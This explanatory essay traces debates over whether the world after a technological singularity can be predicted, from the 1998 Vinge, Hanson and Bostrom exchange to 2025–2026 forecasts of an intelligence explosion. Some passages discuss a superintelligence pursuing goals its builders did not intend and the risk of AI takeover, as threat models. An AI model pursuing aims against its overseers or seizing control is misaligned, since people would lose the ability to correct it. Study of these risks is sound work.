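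In 1998 Bostrom added that the unpredictability claim creates "a mental block". Claiming that nothing can be known about the world after a singularity is much stronger than claiming that people know little about it. Anyone who believed the stronger claim would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity instead of a bad one. In decision theory, the expected value of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o|a)·U(o), where P(o|a) is the probability of o given a and U(o) is how good o is. If nothing can be known about how present actions affect the outcome, P(o|a) is the same for every action, so careful safety research has the same expected value as reckless haste.

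Vinge did not believe the claim that nothing can be predicted past a singularity. In his essay, he compares the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He hopes that people can set the initial conditions well, but admits that the right nudge may not be clear.

Bostrom's point does not refute the thesis, though. It shows that the thesis has a depressing consequence, but the thesis could still be true. To refute it, Bostrom needed to predict something. His point does show that people risk little by acting as if the thesis were false. If steering is hopeless, they lose little beyond the effort of trying, and if it isn't, they may gain a great deal.

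### Bostrom's own predictions

The boldest of Bostrom's several predictions was that superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The reasoning is that matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose, so the prediction requires little knowledge of what the superintelligence wants. Astronomers have seen no sign of such a wave, which is some evidence against the prediction, because a wave moving at half the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years, a fifty-thousandth of the galaxy's age. Vinge had suggested that advanced civilisations exist but are too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom rejected this, but he could say instead that such civilisations are very rare, which is consistent with his prediction. In his reply, Vinge thought that civilisations destroying themselves would explain the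 silence better than singularities do. He also wondered whether superhuman minds might prefer other places, such as the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster.

Bostrom's appeal to economics is more modest. If many independent agents compete after the singularity, some of their behaviour should follow from economic rationality. An agent that keeps paying more for energy than it earns by using it, for example, will run out of resources, however clever it is. But this prediction holds only if there are competitors, and Bostrom suspected that a single agent might control everything, which would leave it free to be wasteful.

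The most ambitious proposal was to predict the world after a singularity by working out what the people who build the superintelligence will value. The argument was that people will create the superintelligence, or become it, and can therefore influence what it wants, and that its technology will then let it make the world match its wants. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis". It holds that history has a fairly small number of tracks, one for each plausible set of values, and that once events are on a track they continue to its end, which is the arrangement of matter that contains as much as possible of whatever is valued on that track.

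This works only if the forecaster knows who will build the system and what they value, the builders succeed in giving it those values, and no rival interferes. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. Bostrom allowed for failure only through "a serious mistake". His book *Superintelligence*, published sixteen years later, is largely about how easy that mistake would be to make.

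Another commenter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, argued that if moral questions have true answers, superintelligent minds will be better than people at finding them and more likely to act on them. What their builders wanted would then matter little. Bostrom thought Yudkowsky was projecting human psychology onto machines, and that a superintelligence could without contradiction devote itself to filling the universe with park benches. Both men were willing to imagine vast intelligence, but they expected different worlds because they disagreed about where its goals would come from.

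Bostrom also saw that knowing the superintelligence's goal might not be enough to predict the outcome. Even a forecaster who knew for certain that it wanted as much pleasure as possible could not say what the universe would look like, because nobody knows which physical structures produce the most pleasure. Nor does anyone know what it would be like to be one of those structures.

### Words that end the discussion

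Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the singularity "the Spike", cited a complaint by Anders Sandberg. Long before his survey of nine meanings of the term, Sandberg had divided singularities into three types. In a "Transcension", people or their successors become something completely different and unknowable. An "Inflexion Point" is the moment when progress begins to slow after a long acceleration. The third type, the "Prediction Horizon", is Vinge's wall.

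Sandberg thought the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it is so overwhelming. Many discussions of it stop at the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, which he compared to believers closing a question with "It is the Will of God". Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after a singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans in turn. Broderick worried that people who put off the analysis because it is too frightening or too silly may lose their chance to influence what happens.

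David Brin, a physicist and novelist, was suspicious because Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists and enthusiasts for nuclear power had each expected some branch of knowledge to lift humanity to a new level, often with contempt for the society around them. He still thought a singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept", though that is a reason to hope for one rather than to expect it. Vinge admitted to the same temptation, saying he suspected that he had come to the subject in the hope that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need.

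In his own contribution, Sandberg continued the discussion by asking whether the first group to get a powerful technology would leave everyone else behind for good. That depends on whether the technology improves faster than it spreads, so he looked at how earlier inventions had spread. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", and by 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one. He also noted that the United States had failed to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Neither case proves anything about superintelligence, but forecasters can use both in their arguments.

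### Goldfish, insects and the limits of physics

Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem to have no abstract understanding at all. People have general language, which can describe things far outside their experience, and they already have theories of computation, logic and the mind. Physicists had learned a good deal about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously, before anyone had a useful one. Groups also understand things that no member does. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, gave the example of the Boeing 747, which reportedly no single person fully understands. So a person might grasp the general nature of a superior mind without being able to follow its thoughts. Hanson saw "no sharp horizon" and expected prediction to get gradually harder further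 into the future, as it usually does.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but for some years he had found views like Hanson's more and more plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good hunches supplied by a huge unconscious organisation below it. People could imagine such a mind, though it would be strange.

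Vinge still saw one reason to speak of a singularity rather than a horizon. A horizon suggests a traveller who stays the same person and sees further with each step. Vinge thought the change might be more like a four-cell embryo becoming a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had simply moved on to better things.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, accepted a comparison even less flattering than the goldfish, that people are to posthumans as insects are to people, and argued that it supports forecasting. Insects probably understand nothing, but their instincts contain a working model of the world that includes human beings. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with people. None of these insects could predict an election or a sonnet,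 but they can predict what matters to them. People might likewise predict a few plain facts about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

The insect example also has less comforting implications. Insects adapted to human beings through natural selection over thousands of generations, as those with bad models of people died. People would not get that many attempts. Even a butterfly's evolved model fails completely when somebody drains the meadow to build a car park.

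The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that the world after superintelligence would be completely unpredictable. To predict something, in his view, is to give some outcomes a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Complete unpredictability would therefore mean having no grounds for thinking any possible future more likely than any other.

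Forecasters can at least rule some things out. Under special relativity, signals that travel faster than light would make it possible to send messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible for any mind. Mathematics also sets limits. In the problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to work out a logic circuit's output from a short description of the circuit. A description a few hundred symbols long can define a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no method, even one devised by a superintelligence, can solve every case of the problem quickly on an ordinary computer.

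Researchers can also discover new limits without new physics. In 1982 they used facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen admitted that these limits are not what most people want to know about. He was unsure how much anyone could say about politics and society after superintelligence, given how badly people forecast them now.

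### From whether to when

Vinge's final position in 1998 was that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) could hardly object to that. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants a billion years from now may be hard to imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that changes on this scale would take a few years and start within a few decades.

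Hanson read the argument for such speed as a claim that progress gets faster when processors do. He objected that growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers might matter only once their total power rivalled that of all human brains. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy would double about every two years, many times faster than today but perhaps still too slow for Vinge's scenario.

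On 16 September Hanson gave up. As far as he could tell, Vinge used "singularity" to mean just that big changes would come with superhumans, and would not defend his views about the dates and the speed as part of the concept. Hanson didn't mention a problem with this retreat. The weaker the unpredictability thesis becomes, the more it depends on how quickly prediction gets harder. That depends on the speed of change, on which the two men had made no progress.

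### Predicting the win without the moves

In 1998 Yudkowsky answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Ten years later he gave a more useful answer in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay that begins with the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess Kasparov's next move can only look for the best move he can find, and he would make the same guess for Mr. G. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't seem to help him predict the moves, but it does let him predict that Kasparov will probably win.

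Chess ratings put a number on this. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. If Kasparov is rated 2,850 and Mr. G 2,600, then d = 250 and E is about 0.81. Someone who doesn't know how the knight moves can calculate this, because it uses only the results of past games.

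Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each crossing, the visitor has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight. With twenty crossings there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. The visitor can't predict which one the friend will follow, but can predict that the car will arrive at the airport.

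A reader objected, in the online discussion *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, that coins behave in the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but the share of heads in many tosses will be close to half, and coins aren't intelligent. The objection is fair, since unpredictable steps with a predictable result don't prove that a mind is involved. But if roadworks close the main road, the friend takes another one and still reaches the airport, whereas if somebody bends the coin, the share of heads changes and nothing brings it back to half. A prediction based on a goal can hold despite obstacles that the forecaster never thought of.

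For the same reason, the prediction is worthless if the forecaster is wrong about the goal. In losing chess, a variant of the game, the player who gets rid of all his pieces wins. A spectator who thinks he is watching ordinary chess would expect the stronger player to end up with more pieces, and the stronger that player is, the more reliably the spectator would be wrong. If the friend is a kidnapper, good driving only makes the visitor more certain to miss the flight. So this argument helps people predict a superintelligence whose aims they know, but misleads them if they have misjudged those aims.

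How well we can predict a stronger mind also depends on how much it can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The program can only make chess moves, so its behaviour outside the game is easy to predict. A superintelligence that acts in the whole world has no such limit except the laws of physics.

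### Hanson's world of copied minds

Hanson spent years working to show that the world after a singularity could be studied. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. It then applies standard economics, along with some physics and sociology, to a society of these emulations, or "ems".

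The central inference is that em wages fall close to subsistence, even though the economy as a whole grows enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that an em does work worth $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour in computer hardware, energy and cooling. Whoever makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so people keep making copies, and the added workers push the wage down. If each doubling of their number lowers the wage by a fifth, it reaches the cost of running an em after about 17 or 18 doublings. A human population would take centuries to double that often, but software can be copied as fast as factories can supply computers. Humans can't compete at that wage, so they live on whatever property they own, if they own any.

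Hanson's argument that wages would fall assumes that copying ems is cheap, that those who control the copies want the money, and that nobody manages to restrict the copying. It doesn't require knowing what ems think about. A worldwide limit on copies would keep wages up, as a guild does. Hanson expected competition to defeat most such limits, which is an ordinary economic judgment like those people make about cartels.

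The main criticism of the book is that it tells us little about minds that were never human. Ems are human beings in another medium, with human motives, so social science applies to them almost by construction. Other minds might not mind poverty or value their own survival, and they might not be separate individuals who can be counted and paid. The book's assumption that brain emulation would arrive before other advanced AI also looks poor in 2026, when the most capable AI systems are trained on data and nobody has emulated a human brain. The wage argument may still apply, since trained systems are also cheap to copy, but the chapters on em friendship and em cities do not. Hanson also did not try to describe what would follow the age of ems, which he thought might last only a year or two by the calendar.

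### What can still not be predicted

The claim that nothing can be predicted past a singularity is false. The speed of light will still limit a superintelligence, and nobody in the 1998 exchange, including Vinge, held to the claim throughout an essay. Even people who want the singularity to remain mysterious usually predict something about it. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that we can expect profound changes without knowing what superintelligent beings will intend. That is right, but expecting profound changes is itself a prediction, because it gives a low probability to every future in which life goes on much as before.

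Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, treats predictability as a matter of degree that varies between aspects of the future. It doesn't always decline with time. A traveller's position an hour into a journey may be very uncertain, but after five hours she is almost sure to be at her destination. The future is somewhat predictable if we can rule out even one scenario or have a reason to think one future more likely than another.

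Vinge was right about detail. Forecasters can't say what an afternoon will be like in a world that superhuman minds have rebuilt, and it is hard to think of a method that would let them. He was nearly as right about mechanism, because a forecaster who could say how a superintelligence will cure a disease or build a power station would already have invented the method. For most purposes this ignorance does little harm, just as a visitor being driven to the airport doesn't need to know the route.

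Whether forecasts can be based on values is an open question. A forecaster who knew what the most powerful agents wanted could say a good deal about the result, but one who was wrong about their aims would make confident mistakes. If the aims are unknown, the forecaster has only Bostrom's less specific arguments that resources are useful for most purposes and that competition puts wasteful agents at a disadvantage. A forecaster might conclude from these that the solar system's energy will be used, but not whether any of it will be used to keep people alive.

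## Forecasts of an intelligence explosion made in 2025 and 2026

Few people can judge the probability of a singularity directly, so forecasters usually break it into steps. Shortly before 2011 the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had taken part in the 1998 exchange with Vinge, published a simple way of doing this. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, distinguished three events, each of which requires the one before:

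- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence until they are far above people.
- C: this changes the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

The probability of a singularity is then

p(C) = p(C|B) · p(B|A) · p(A).

Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person could defend for each factor, given how little anyone understood about brains or machine intelligence. He ruled out extreme values of p(A), because choosing 0.01 would mean claiming to know why machines can't think, and choosing 0.99 would mean claiming to know that no obstacle lies ahead and that civilisation will last the century. He allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two factors and 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. Multiplying the three factors gives an overall probability between 0.2% and 73%. The narrower ranges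 he thought moderate people would hold give about 1% to about 50%.

One of his readers objected that the result depends on how many steps the forecaster chooses to write down. Splitting p(C|B) into two steps, each with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, gives a combined range of 0.04 to 0.81. Nielsen answered that the product is an identity, so adding a step changes nothing. That is true of the probabilities but not of his ranges, which he based on general caution rather than evidence about each step. Another reader pointed out that human-level software could transform the world by being copied, as in Hanson's work, without improving itself. In that case C does not require B, and the formula omits some ways to reach C.

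Most of the evidence since then concerns the first factor. Even the cautious forecasters of 2026 give dates around 2050 for something close to A, so a person who keeps to Nielsen's ceiling might now set p(A) at 0.9. His moderate range then becomes 5% to 58%. The lower end has risen more than fourfold, but the sceptic and the enthusiast still differ tenfold, entirely because they disagree about what happens after machines reach human level.

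### When software improves itself

Most current forecasts of step B rely on one model, in which AI systems take over AI research and their discoveries make the software more efficient, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Ideas also get harder to find, so it is unclear whether this loop speeds up or dies away.

The answer depends on a parameter usually called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. Once AIs do all the research, each doubling also doubles the workforce, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

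2^(1/r) / 2.

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first takes three months. With r = 1.4, the next ones take 2.5, 2.0 and 1.7 months, and infinitely many doublings take about 17 months in total, which satisfies Ord's condition for a singularity. With r = 0.8, the next ones take 3.6, 4.2 and 5.0 months, so progress slows down. In the toy economy where AIs pay for more AIs, the difficulty of finding ideas did not affect the result, because the economy could always buy more hardware. Here the number of chips is fixed, so the difficulty of finding ideas determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

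In *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?*, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho (2024) of the research group Epoch AI used past software progress to estimate r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, r has a 58% chance of being above 1. Davidson and Houlden concluded that full automation of AI research would probably (about 60%) produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and had about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years of progress in that time.

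Using 0.6 for p(B|A) in Nielsen's formula, with 0.9 for p(A) and his moderate range for p(C|B), gives 16% to 43%. The 60% doesn't quite match Nielsen's factor, since three years of progress in one year might not leave people far behind. It is also a judgment about a parameter that nobody has measured for AI research as a whole, and whose range is wide enough to allow either an explosion or a gradual slowdown.

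The main objection to the model is that research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments need computing power. A project might take ten weeks, with four for design and coding and six for training runs. AI researchers who did the design and coding instantly would shorten it to six weeks, but adding a million more of them wouldn't shorten it further. Defenders reply that better software also makes experiments need less computing power, and that better researchers waste fewer experiments. But if a discovery must be tested on the largest AI models before it counts, those savings may not help much, because the largest models keep growing.

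In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate whether researchers can substitute for computing power. In their first specification, researchers largely could. In their second, which assumed that useful experiments have to keep pace with the size of the best models, they could not. The result depends more on the choice of assumption than on the data, and an outsider can't easily settle which assumption better describes how research works.

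### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best-known forecast built on this loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could have taken that essay for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo, and he left in 2024.

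In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds coding agents good enough to speed up its own research. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. These dates were only partly the authors' best guess, though many readers took them that way. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

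In December 2025, a new model replaced the one behind the AI 2027 scenario. Its forecasts were May 2031 for an "automated coder" and July 2034 for superintelligence, as Isshiki (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Newspapers presented this as a retreat of several years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their personal medians had shifted gradually. To reduce the confusion, they also changed the public model's default settings from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's.

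They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The model relied on "time horizons" measured by the evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo now thought this length doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder needed to complete 80% of one-year tasks instead of 80% of three-year tasks.

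In a simple extrapolation, these two adjustments look modest but bring the date forward by about two years. With one-hour tasks as the starting point and 2,000 working hours to a year, the old figures give 12.6 doublings, which take 69 months, and the new ones give 11 doublings, which take 44 months.

By the middle of 2026 the AI Futures Project was unhappy with forecasting from time horizons, since nobody could say what length corresponds to full automation. It added two more methods, one based on company revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months,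 and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

The weak point is the starting value. One METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR believed that the developers who expected the most from AI had tended not to take part. An internal survey in April 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, averaged 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true factor of 4 was very unlikely, if that means AI helps as much as making every employee four times faster at everything. With a starting value of 1.04 and the same doubling time, the automated coder would arrive in early 2030.

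All three methods produced similar dates, which gave Kokotajlo some confidence in them. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had produced it, because all three methods extrapolate from the recent pace of the same companies, and the same few people chose the inputs for each. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

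They also cleared up an ambiguity that had affected every earlier date. Their forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the authors had always assumed this, although their published material implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. The forecasts are therefore conditional on there being no slowdown, and there may be one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If there is a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the forecast event past 2027, a 50% forecast for the end of 2027 falls to 30%.

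The authors have been checking the scenario against events, and by mid-2026 they judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The scenario was about right on the gap between American and Chinese models, which was seven months rather than the predicted six. The Chinese government had not merged its AI companies into one project, as it does in the scenario, and the leading American firms were less secure against theft than OpenBrain. The public also paid less attention to AI than predicted, at least in the survey the authors had chosen to track.

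These grades cover the years in which people still did most of the research. *AI 2027*'s distinctive claim is that progress then speeds up enormously within months. A scenario can be right about revenue and benchmarks in 2026 but wrong about this later speedup.

### The positions in late 2026

In November 2026, after METR published a study of Anthropic's research, Lifland and his co-authors moved their forecast earlier again. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the revision in *Quickly, There's No Time* and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In a May 2026 post that Futu quotes, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had given a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028.

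In the same weeks, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke about the risk of an AI takeover at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Patel also hosted the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The largest organised groups of forecasters are the users of the forecasting site Metaculus and the panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

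| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | First general AI | Median November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI able to do all white-collar work, if nobody deliberately slows down | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | 60% by the end of 2028 |
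| Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this comes by 2100 | Median 2050 |
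| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

The gap of about twenty years between Patel and the Institute's panel comes partly from wording. The panel's test requires an AI to beat strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate can delay the date by decades. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which were a main reason for Patel's change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. Wording and timing do not explain all of the disagreement, though, because Erdil made his forecast in the same month as Patel, knew the same results, and still expects full automation around 2040.

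Metaculus forecasters expect 28 months to pass between a weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Counted from September 2027, their median date for weakly general AI, this puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median date for general AI. Medians of different questions don't have to add up, and 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. The definitions probably explain more of the discrepancy. To count as general AI on Metaculus, a system has to pass a two-hour Turing test and also assemble a complicated model car, so one far better than any human at mathematics and politics could fail because it lacked good robot hands.

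The range around the general AI date runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Anyone who quotes only "November 2030" is leaving out most of what the forecasters believe. (Metaculus also asks what the world will be like five years after AGI, and some writers, such as Ren and Khoja, publish dated predictions for decades beyond it.)

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they decline to frame their forecast as a date. They think people and organisations will have to change before AI has most of its effects, and that the speed of this change will determine how soon those effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

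Their argument bears more on Nielsen's third factor than on his second. A hospital's staff, regulators, insurers and patients all have to agree before it works differently. An AI company has far fewer people to persuade, and it controls its own computers. Research inside such a company could accelerate a great deal while hospitals, courts and building sites changed at roughly their old speed. That would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, but the world would stay recognisable for some time. How long depends on whether the resulting systems could bypass slow institutions or reform them, and the three authors and the *AI 2027* team disagree about this.

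### Is progress speeding up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved many forecasts. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

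The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check how it reached them.

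METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more data came in. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

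Employees in the study who used the best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. If that is roughly true, 12 times the labour is producing about twice the progress, much as the compute objection predicts. This comparison is rough, because the productivity figure describes the newest model and the progress figure of 1.9 covers a whole year. If the employees greatly exaggerated, the uplift method has a poor basis, because it uses surveys of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

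More direct evidence of AI's role in improving AI comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the company's data that Claude would lead most of this work by mid-2027 and that the work would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. However, Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. The company also presumably handed over the easiest projects first, so the last tenth of the work could take longer to automate than the first half.

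In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196* (2026), the company proposed the loss as a measure for pacing development. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from the record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. It is harder to tune a model to this measure than to a public benchmark, and the evidence comes from a second company. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in useful work.

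AI progress can accelerate without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of AI ability, and tested how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attributed to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem before answering. A new technique like this can raise the growth rate once without causing it to keep rising. World population growth sped up in the 1950s for a similar reason: death rates fell, and for a while the result looked like von Foerster's loop. METR's findings from October point more towards feedback, since METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but a year of data is a short record for distinguishing a one-time rise in the growth rate from a continuing one.

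There is also evidence that benchmarks overstate AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with data on how people at OpenAI use its systems. The length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, and most work has neither. METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. AI research includes many such tasks, so the feedback loop of AI improving AI could run on them for some time, but choosing which problem to work on is not well specified.

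### Almost everyone expected too little

In October 2026, Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

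Some forecasts were well below the actual results. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most others on the same panel expected. The score reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which forecast very rapid progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion for September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

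The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

Some forecasters predicted AI progress about a year ahead fairly well, at least on familiar benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey in which people forecast benchmark results for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The forecasts were also close on several other tests. They were clearly too low only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they missed by 20 percentage points.

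Todd attributes his own mistakes to uncertainty about the pace of AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. If many other forecasters reasoned the same way, their misses on mathematics, coding and revenue are closer to one error than to a dozen independent ones, which makes them much weaker evidence of a general bias among forecasters.

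Still, it is a reason to move the slower forecasts earlier. The Institute's superforecasters belong to the group that Todd found furthest behind, and their median of 2047 was 21 years away when they gave it. If progress is twice as fast as they expect, the date becomes late 2036. This correction assumes that their error about benchmarks also applies to the last and most difficult occupations on the panel's list, which nobody has tested.

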